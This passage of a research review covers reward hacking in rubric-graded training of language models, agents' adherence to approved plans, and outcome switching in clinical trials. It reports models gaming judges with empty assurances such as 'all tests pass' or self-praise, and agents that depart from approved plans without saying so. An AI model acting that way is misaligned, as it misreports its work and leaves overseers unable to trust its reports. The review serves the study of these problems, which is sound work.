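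With dropout hiding half the criteria, the largest model's average score late in training, as graded by a stronger judge, was 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4%. Scores still declined, but more slowly. The science model without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping its training at that point would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

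A developer could use the stronger judge to tell when to stop training, but it costs about twenty times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They had the model answer with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as training teaches the model what the rubric asks for. In each of their four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

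The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the criteria, higher than any trained version scored without them. Agents can usually see the headings their reports require, so they can fill in most of them from the start. Rewarding them for this teaches them little except how to do it with less effort.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Neither grouping nor dropout helps if the judge credits missing content. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how often this happens by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and having another model delete everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, only about 11 points less than the 93.1% it gave when the generic statements were deleted and the required content was kept. For the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 69.8%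 and 95.0%.

Their remedy has the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer includes the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. A judge with the log would score the claim "All 43 tests pass" as present but unsupported, so it would earn nothing. During training, the method also rewrites vague criteria, changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", for example. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps missing.

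MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6 to 20.4 percentage points over standard GRPO. The largest gain came from a model on which standard GRPO had done badly. On that model, standard GRPO scored 51.6%, MetaRubric 72.0%, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of the standard algorithm, 70.8%. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by only 1.2 points on a hard subset of HealthBench and 2.6 on a dental X-ray benchmark. A fresh model trained on the final, improved rubric scored 9.0 on the HealthBench subset, below the 10.6 that another model reached with the original. Each of these results comes from a single training run, but they suggest that a developer can't improve a rubric once and then reuse it.

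Other methods address the same weaknesses. *CARE* (2026) also rewrites flawed criteria during training and adds new ones as tricks appear. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs where it can and shows the judge only the material each criterion needs. *OPD Before RL* (2026) has the judge quote the text that earns each credit when it regrades suspicious answers. In one of its runs, all eight answers earned full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric no longer separated good answers from bad ones on those questions.

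### Assurances of success

*OPD Before RL* regraded answers that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. Such claims can earn high scores by themselves. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports the same problem early in its training runs, when a model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers retrained the judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one of which required the response to be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". They report that these changes solved the problem.

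*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to simulate the environments that agents act in, for example by predicting what a computer terminal would print after a given command. A judge rated the predictions for qualities such as factuality and consistency. The model learned to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the predicted output and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, neither of which made the predictions more accurate.

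The Qwen team took several measures against this. They gave programs that check the output a tenth of the weight in the reward. Where only one output is possible, they told the judge to accept only an exact match, so that praise would not raise the reward. They also removed the model's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge. This model was simulating an environment, not reporting on its own work, but the inserted sentence could appear unchanged in a work report.

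A ban on self-evaluation is harder to apply to work reports than to medical answers. A medical answer is no worse for leaving out comments on its own quality, but an agent reporting on its work has to say whether the job succeeded. Only a judge with the log can therefore tell a true "all tests pass" from an empty assurance.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deliberately induced reward hacking by adding a bonus for self-praise to an otherwise normal reward. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. In a separate experiment on following instructions, the model took 478 steps to start exploiting self-praise, compared with 301 for a favored layout and 116 for favored words. Early in training, answers containing self-praise tended to be worse, so the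 ordinary part of the reward discouraged it.

In work reports, the association is probably reversed. Most reports that say "all tests pass" presumably come from jobs where the tests did pass, so ordinary training would reinforce the phrase from the start. If how early a model learns such a habit depends on this association, as the study suggests, agents could learn to use the phrase as an empty assurance sooner than the medical model learned to praise itself.

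### Training on plans and reports

A few experiments score plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using goals and ten-item rubrics drawn from published papers. A frozen copy of the starting model judged each plan against its rubric and seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws". A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines. Plans kept getting longer in early runs, so the researchers capped them at 750 words.

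Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and thought they met the stated requirements better in 77.1%. But they judged the trained model's plans clearer to execute in only 43.7% of comparisons, and more feasible, which included avoiding unnecessary steps, in only 36.4%. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but began to diverge from a stronger judge's, and later plans contained more superfluous detail, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. The study shows that rubric training can produce plans that experts prefer, but nobody carried out the plans, so it doesn't show that the resulting research would go better.

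Other training methods score the link between an agent's steps and its final answer. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) rewards an agent for covering the points in its plan and for the share of its intermediate text that reappears in the final report. This ties the report to earlier work, but an agent can also raise its score by copying text it hasn't understood. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, deducts 0.6 if the final response comes with no reasoning, so one meaningless sentence of reasoning would avoid the deduction.

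*MIRA* (2026), a medical diagnosis system, uses a stricter test. Judges check whether the answer fits the agent's recorded steps and the evidence from its tools, but the agent is rewarded for consistency only when the diagnosis is correct. If the same rule were applied to work reports, an agent would get no credit for accurately reporting a failed job, which is the case confessions are meant to cover.

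None of these experiments scores an agent's reports on its own work with a rubric and then checks them against the log to track false claims over training. OpenAI's training of Codex comes closest, but it targeted honesty about impossible tasks rather than a list of required items. Applying the question-answering results to work reports is therefore an inference. It seems fairly safe for padding and stock phrases, which appeared with several models, judges and subjects. It is less certain for false claims, because a judge with the log can check whether the tests passed, while a judge of medical advice has no comparable record.

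## Whether agents follow their plans

A judge with the log can also compare a plan with what the agent did, but how much a departure matters depends on what the plan is for. If the plan is a working aid that helps the agent keep a long job in order, dropping half the steps hardly matters as long as the work turns out well. A plan can also be a commitment, which reviewers use to know what to expect, much as readers of a clinical trial use the outcomes registered beforehand to know what the researchers will measure.

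Suppose the librarian has approved the four-step plan for the late fee. While reading the code, the agent finds a second copy of the faulty rule in the program that sends reminder emails, and corrects that too. This improves the website, but the librarian approved only a change to fees and may not know that the emails have changed. The plan still works as a commitment if the agent asks before making the extra change or records that it departed from the plan.

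### Approval before any edit

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* describes how a team can treat a plan as a commitment. The engineer asks Claude for a plan that lists the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will verify it. They then ask which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected, and revise the plan until another engineer could carry it out without having seen the conversation. The approved plan goes into the code repository as plan.md, and a later review compares the finished change with it.

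Anthropic suggests measuring how many changes merge from the first attempt, how long each takes from approval to merging, how much rework it needs, and how often the merged change still matches plan.md. Only the last measures adherence, and it is easy to score well on because Anthropic also tells engineers to update plan.md whenever the implementation departs from it, and suggests an automatic check to keep the two consistent. These updates keep the file accurate, but they also mean that a match doesn't show whether the agent followed the plan the engineer approved. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare the merged change with the approved version of plan.md in the repository's history.

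Approving a plan controls when an agent starts editing but does little to control what it changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, approval usually switches Claude either to a mode where the engineer reviews each edit or to one where a second model blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond the request. The block on edits before approval doesn't apply in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. xAI warns that its own plan mode blocks editing tools until approval but doesn't block shell commands, which can also write to files. xAI's approval screen appears even when the plan is empty.

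People seem to read agents' plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, while the website Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, says that they reject 39% of plans. But users may then read the plan instead of checking the work. Several developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), one reviewer wrote that an agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". When the agent's result was wrong, reviewers who saw a flowchart of its process judged correctly 39% of the time, compared with 65% for the best other display, though the study did not balance the tasks across displays.

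Checking a change against its plan also requires that someone kept the plan. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for plans in the folders where coding tools store them. They found 85 files in ten repositories, 66 of them in one repository. Teams may keep plans elsewhere, but few seem to keep them beside the code.

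### Scoring compliance

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs in real software. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with new tests. Liu and colleagues converted each run's log into a sequence of phases and scored it in three ways.

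Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once. Order compliance (POC) looks at when each phase first appears, finds the largest set of phases that are in the planned order, and divides its size by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent does something the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is their geometric mean:

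$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

An agent that only navigates and patches covers two of the four phases, so its phase compliance is 0.5. The two phases are in the right order, but order compliance also divides by four, so it is 0.5 too. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. The overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. In Liu and colleagues' example of such a run, the patch did not fix the fault.

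| What the agent does | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four, but reproduces the fault before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four in order, and runs the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Navigates and patches only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

Skipping a phase lowers two of the three scores. The formula also penalizes an agent for running the project's existing tests, a step that Liu and colleagues consider good practice but that the standard plan leaves out.

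### What happened when the plan changed

The study tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Each model worked with the standard plan, with no plan, and with six variations of it. The variations removed reproduction or validation, added runs of the existing tests or a summary of changes, moved patching ahead of reproduction, or repeated the standard plan every five steps. The main experiments used 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs.

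All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan. The drop was largest for the two DeepSeek models, although they had often skipped or reordered phases when they had the plan. Without it, they mostly just navigated and patched. A plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it strictly.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs where they fixed the fault. GPT-5 mini, if anything, followed it more closely in runs where it failed, because it tended to skip reproduction on easy faults and follow the plan on hard ones. The plan could also hinder the agent. Each model fixed 11 to 34 faults without a plan that it had failed to fix with one. Repeated runs showed that chance explained many of these cases, but 4 to 16 faults per model remained. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction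 test and then keep revising its patch to pass that test.

An incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced faults more consistently with no plan than with one that left out only the reproduction phase. Agents may treat a list of steps as complete, which would make them less likely to take a step it omits. If so, a reporting template that omits an important check could discourage agents from doing that check. Part of DeepSeek-R1's decline, however, came from malformed tool calls. With the reproduction phase removed from its plan, it wrote commands on 349 tasks as plain text that the software could not execute.

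Reminders raised success in all four models, but they raised compliance only in DeepSeek-V3. Adding extra steps could hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 did noticeably worse when told to run the existing tests at the start and end, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from the fault.

In the variation most like a reporting requirement, the agent was told to summarize its changes before submitting them. Success rates barely changed for three models, so writing the summary took little or nothing away from their repairs. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, failed 413 tasks because of malformed tool calls. But the summary came after the repair was finished, and nobody scored it. The multitask model predicts that agents will shift effort to the report when the report earns reward, which this experiment did not test.

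SWE-agent supplied these plans, so the results measure how well agents follow a generic procedure, not plans they wrote themselves. The four models are also no longer among the strongest. Compliance was 13% lower on average on 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

A follow-up study, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), tried enforcing the plan with a monitor called LivePlan. It uses fixed rules to detect when an agent is about to patch before finding the fault or submit without validating. It then blocks the action and sends advice, often written by a stronger model. Success rose by an average of 9.9 percentage points across two benchmarks and three models, one of them DeepSeek-V3 from the earlier study. Only part of the gain comes from holding agents to the plan, since LivePlan also interrupts loops and stalled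 work. On SWE-bench Pro, success rose by 1.7 to 5.8 points when the monitor gave only prewritten advice, compared with 5.5 to 15.2 points for the full system.

### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested newer models on their own plans. The agent wrote a plan and kept it in view while working, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. A run counted as faithful only if every checkable step appeared in the log in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. On SWE-bench Verified, 12% to 25% of runs were faithful, depending on the model. For plans of six or seven steps, the range was 4% to 16%. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, 42% to 68% of runs were faithful.

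This all-or-nothing test makes agents look less reliable than Liu and colleagues' formula does, because the formula gives partial credit. An agent with a 75% chance of keeping to each step, independently of the others, will follow all of a five-step plan only 24% of the time. Adherence is also hard to judge. Two people who checked 100 runs of simulated household tasks agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic check agreed with each of them about as weakly. When Liu and colleagues assigned single actions to four broad phases, agreement was 0.99, but broad phases give a reviewer less information.

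Writing a plan did not reliably help agents fix more faults. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 38.4% of faults without a plan and 36.0% with one, while Qwen3.6 rose from 17.9% to 22.3% and Gemma 4 barely changed. Forcing agents to follow a fixed plan raised DeepSeek-V4's rate only slightly, from 36.0% to 37.2%, but roughly doubled Gemma 4's, from 12.6% to 24.7%.

A judge's rating of a plan was also a poor predictor of whether the agent would succeed. On the household tasks, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.18. This figure may understate the value of good planning, because most average ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. Still, a developer who rewarded an agent for highly rated plans would be rewarding something with little visible connection to results.

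Users also notice when agents depart from their plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures described in Reddit posts, of which 11.5% involved an agent departing from an expected or approved course. The paper paraphrases one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The 11.5% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents depart from plans. The share for a wider category, which also includes ignored instructions, fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. Agents may have started following plans and instructions more closely, but complaints about runaway or wasteful work also grew, which would lower the share by itself.

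### What a compliance score cannot show

An average score can hide which steps an agent skips. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 6,541 agent commits (saved sets of changes) against the standing instructions that software projects write for agents. Agents followed some instructions consistently and others never. A reviewer who knew only the average might spot-check everything equally, when it would be better to find the neglected instructions and enforce those.

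A score based on phases also gives full credit for a step that accomplishes nothing. Liu and colleagues' method counts validation whenever the agent creates or runs a new test after patching, whatever the test checks. In the library case, the agent could test a book returned a week early. Neither the old nor the new code would charge a fee for it, so the test would pass and validation would count as done. The librarian could catch this by running the new test on the old code. If the test passes there too, it is no evidence that the patch fixed the fault.

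Other evaluators have a model read the run and interpret its steps. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) framework, which has separate judges for plan adherence and plan quality. The adherence judge checks whether the agent's actions follow each step of its plan. The quality judge checks whether the plan suits the goal, since an agent can strictly follow a plan that doesn't solve the user's problem. If the agent replans, the adherence judge uses the new plan, and the quality judge checks whether it addresses the reason for the change. The agent in the library could therefore revise its plan to include the emails without losing credit.

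Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 59 runs of a research agent in which people had marked 281 errors. Of these, 65 were adherence errors, and 52 of the 65 were high-impact. The adherence judge caught 89% of them, but only about half of its flags matched an adherence error that people had marked. Some of the judges' unmatched flags were real errors that the annotators had missed. The adherence judge's scores on a three-point scale agreed with a person's 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues object that judges of this kind are costly and potentially unstable. When repeated, the adherence judge was fairly consistent, with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1, but the plan-quality judge scored only 0.63 before Jia and colleagues refined its instructions.

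Because so many of the adherence judge's flags are doubtful, Jia and colleagues recommend it for debugging, where a person reviews each flag, and prefer more precise judges for shaping rewards. Liu and colleagues likewise advise against maximizing compliance, because agents sometimes have good reason to depart from a plan. Rewarding compliance would also encourage trivial tests and, where agents write their own plans, vaguer plans. A plan such as "Read the code, make the change, check that it works" is very easy to follow and gives a reviewer almost nothing to check the agent's work against. Anthropic's requirement that a stranger could carry out the plan guards against vague plans if someone applies it before approving the plan.

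## What compulsory registration changed in clinical trials

Medical researchers have had to publish plans for about two decades, so there is far more evidence about that requirement than about agents' plans. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by assigning some of them at random to receive it and comparing them with the rest. Researchers register a trial by describing it in a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, and should do so before enrolling the first patient. The entry gives the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations and the outcomes the researchers will measure. The primary outcome is the main test of whether the treatment works, and the others are secondary.

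Without a register, a company could leave a trial unpublished if it disliked the result, and doctors might never learn that the trial had taken place. Researchers could also choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. In a heart trial, they might choose among deaths, heart attacks, strokes, hospital stays and blood pressure. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome, and the same chance of showing significant harm. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of a significant benefit on at least one is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%.

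Outcome switching means publishing a trial with different main outcomes from those registered beforehand. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual forms. Researchers may drop a registered primary outcome, demote it to secondary, promote a secondary outcome, introduce a new one or change when they measure an outcome. They can also keep an outcome's name and change its definition. The paper describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding, in which the treatment's apparent effect ranged from large and highly significant to almost nothing. Nobody showed that the original researchers had picked a convenient definition, but the choice was clearly enough to change the conclusion.

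### How registration became compulsory

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required registration of trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. Medical journals extended the requirement in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes leading journals, announced that its members would not consider unregistered trials for publication. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, regard this policy as the main reason registration spread.

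US law followed in 2007 with section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires researchers to register certain trials and submit their results (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2026). The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect in 2017, set out the details, including how to specify an outcome. Results are generally due a year after a trial ends, so the duty to post them began to matter in practice for trials with results due after January 2018.

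### Heart trials before and after

The best-known evidence that registration works comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood-vessel disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, while all 25 published from 2000 onward were.

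| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers in the earlier period could measure many things and report whichever came out best. They found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers in all 12 had presented that result as their main finding, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate. This is an upper limit, since not every researcher would have switched outcomes.

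Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations for the drop. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so the drop probably didn't come from comparing more new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat than a placebo. Unpublished failures from the early years can't easily explain it either, because there would have to be a very large number of them, and researchers publish nearly all NHLBI trials of this size.

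But other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, comparing registered with unregistered trials is the same as comparing late with early ones. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study can't establish cause.

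In the paper, "registered" also means registered before publication, a weaker condition than registered before the trial began. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when no law had yet established the registry, so the researchers probably registered them after work had begun. Late registration could still have committed the researchers to an outcome, but only if they registered before seeing the results.

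Deaths provide a partial check on whether outcome selection explains the fall, because researchers have little room to redefine death from any cause. Among the earlier trials that reported deaths, 5 of 24 showed a significant reduction, compared with at most 1 of 25 later trials. A real drop would suggest that something besides outcome selection was involved, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The 8% figure is also not typical of large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall in the heart trials, but the amount is unknown.

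### Checking papers against plans

Goldacre and colleagues tested whether leading journals hold researchers to their registered plans. They examined all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (the full written plan) dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. They then searched the paper for every planned outcome and for any outcome that was not in the plan. If the paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

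Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The 87% failure rate comes from a strict test, since a trial with a dozen secondary outcomes fails if the paper leaves out just one. Oota and colleagues' all-or-nothing test of agents' plans is harsh for the same reason. The papers for 13 trials (19%) entirely omitted at least one planned primary outcome, which is more worrying because it concerns the main result.

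Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 of 5 |
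| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 of 2 |

The two journals that rejected every letter had the best records on primary outcomes, so a journal's openness to criticism is a poor guide to its reporting. The *BMJ* and *Annals* had only three to five trials each, so their figures could easily be unrepresentative. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, after many readers would have finished with the paper. Only one of the 58 letters led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes.

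All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a checklist for trial reports that requires authors to declare changed outcomes. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with the checklist. It and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although papers in all five journals reported unplanned ones. *JAMA* considered errors in registry entries a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

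The editors of *Annals* made the more substantial objection that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but it doesn't justify leaving a change undeclared. The editors also criticized registry entries as often vague or outdated and preferred to rely on protocols. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. When Goldacre and colleagues asked for one that the paper described as available on request, the drug company refused because it was confidential. *Annals* later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

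The criticism of registries has some basis. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. But when a trial has no single plan to follow, its paper should report that.

### Switching in other trials

A 2015 review, summarized by Goldacre and colleagues, covered 27 studies that compared trials' planned outcomes with their published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome (interquartile range 17% to 45%). Results from later checks of particular fields also vary widely.

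*Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) covers drug trials from the first 17 months of the pandemic. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) covers 101 trials published between 2018 and 2021. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examines cancer drug trials published in 2015 that measured a stand-in for survival, such as tumor growth.

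| Trials | Registered after the start | Switched a primary outcome | Explained the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 drugs | 94 of 251 | 104 of 212 | 16 of 104 |
| Colorectal cancer | 49 of 101 | 23 of 101 | 0 of 23 |
| Cancer drugs | 78 of 216 | 39 of 216 | Not counted |

COVID-19 researchers had good reasons to change their plans, because doctors were learning about a new disease month by month. Those reasons would have been easy to state, but 88 of the 104 papers gave none. In 39 trials the researchers replaced the primary outcome completely, while in 21 they kept it and changed only its timing or how they calculated it. About half of the switches in the cancer drug trials were similarly minor, such as rewording an outcome or choosing one from a registered list.

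It is harder to establish whether researchers switch outcomes to get a better result. Eight studies in the 2015 review examined this and found that switching favored significant results in half the trials. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of 23 discrepancies favored significant results, but Pellat and colleagues found only 6 of 16. All these figures exclude switches for which the paper gave too little information, and those may well include some of the worst cases. Prieto and colleagues also describe a 2019 study of 389 trials, a third of which had changed a registered primary outcome. Those trials reported larger treatment effects on average, which is consistent with researchers picking favorable outcomes, but they may also differ from the other trials in other ways.

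None of these rates show whether registration has made switching rarer. Before registration, readers usually had no earlier statement to compare a paper with, so most switching would have gone unnoticed.

### Late and vague entries

A late entry can satisfy a journal that asks for a registration number, but by then the researchers may have seen some of the data. Of the 94 late COVID-19 registrations, 37 were more than 30 days late. Some researchers don't register at all. Ten years after the editors' rule, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado excluded 74 of 290 cancer papers because they found no registration, although some of those trials may have been registered without the paper mentioning it.

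In the cancer drug trials, researchers who registered late switched outcomes in 24% of trials, compared with 14% for those who registered in advance, though the difference could be due to chance. Researchers who register late can hide a switch by entering the outcomes that the paper is going to report, so the higher rate looks more like carelessness than deliberate concealment.

Researchers can also meet the registration requirement without committing to a specific outcome by registering a vague one. If a trial's registered primary outcome is "improvement in symptoms", its researchers can report any symptom scale, in any week, without contradicting the entry. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found entries that listed several general aims or no primary outcome, and argued that the registry should send such entries back for clarification.

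People who check trials tend to treat vague entries leniently. Pellat and colleagues put three trials with imprecise entries in a separate category instead of counting them as switches. When an entry or paper gave no timing, Kapp and colleagues checked only what the trial's researchers had measured. Both decisions are reasonable because nobody can prove a departure from an unclear plan, but they make a vague entry safer than a precise one, and vague plans give agents the same advantage.

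Some evidence suggests that detailed analysis plans reduce "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Hidden* (Siddique, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that found signs of p-hacking were less common when researchers had filed a detailed plan than when they had only registered the study. More careful researchers may also be more willing to write detailed plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

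### Posting the results

Checking whether researchers have posted their results is much easier than looking for switched outcomes, because a program can compare the posting date with the deadline. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* does this for US trials, naming overdue trials and their sponsors. The institute set up the site because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, was not publicly tracking compliance.

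*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that researchers had posted results on time for 41% of 4,209 trials that were due, and on time or late for 64%. An internal analysis that the FDA released in April (FDA, 2026) found no results for 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law. The implied reporting rate of about 70% may be a modest improvement on 64%, but the two analyses selected trials differently. In Europe, researchers post only 48% of results within the legal time limit, according to *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026), and regulators have announced new enforcement measures.

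According to FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page, the agency first sends a pre-notice asking for voluntary correction. If the violation continues, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance and seek a fine. FDA slides give the maximum as $10,000 a day if the researchers or company don't correct the violation within 30 days of the formal notice. A company can therefore wait for that notice and still avoid the daily penalty by posting its results within 30 days.

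The FDA rarely gets that far. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Its reminders of March 30, 2026 alone covered more than 3,000 trials, though results for some of those trials may have been submitted but not yet passed quality checks. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

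The campaign group UAEM reported that the FDA had never fined anyone and that its formal notices, only five at the time, had usually brought compliance. If so, sending more notices might achieve much even without fines. But five is a small sample, and the FDA may have chosen cases it expected to win.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Registration doesn't remove the motive for switching outcomes, because journals and readers still prefer positive findings. Registered Reports, a type of journal article most common in psychology and related fields, are meant to weaken that motive. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers then check the finished paper against the plan, and researchers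 can add analyses if they label them as unplanned.

In the earlier model of a skipped test, a Registered Report gives as much credit toward publication for admitting the test was skipped as for falsely claiming it was run, so even occasional checks remove the incentive to misreport. Checks also become more likely, because comparing the paper with the approved plan is part of the reviewers' job.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The gap is probably too large to come from the format alone. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, or to repeat earlier studies they doubt. In drug trials, the format would also leave an important incentive in place, because a company guaranteed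 publication still earns more if its drug appears to work.

### Comparing the plan with the work

A dated public plan lets people detect departures from it, but somebody still has to compare the plan with the paper. Ordinary peer review doesn't seem to do this reliably. Kapp and colleagues followed 78 COVID-19 trials from preprint (a version released before peer review) to journal article, and could compare primary outcomes in 69. Peer review corrected none of the switched outcomes, and only one article added an explanation. Siddique and colleagues urge editors and reviewers to ask for the original plan and take the time to compare it with the paper. Goldacre and colleagues think journals could do this faster than their own team did, because an editor who notices a possible discrepancy can ask the authors about it.

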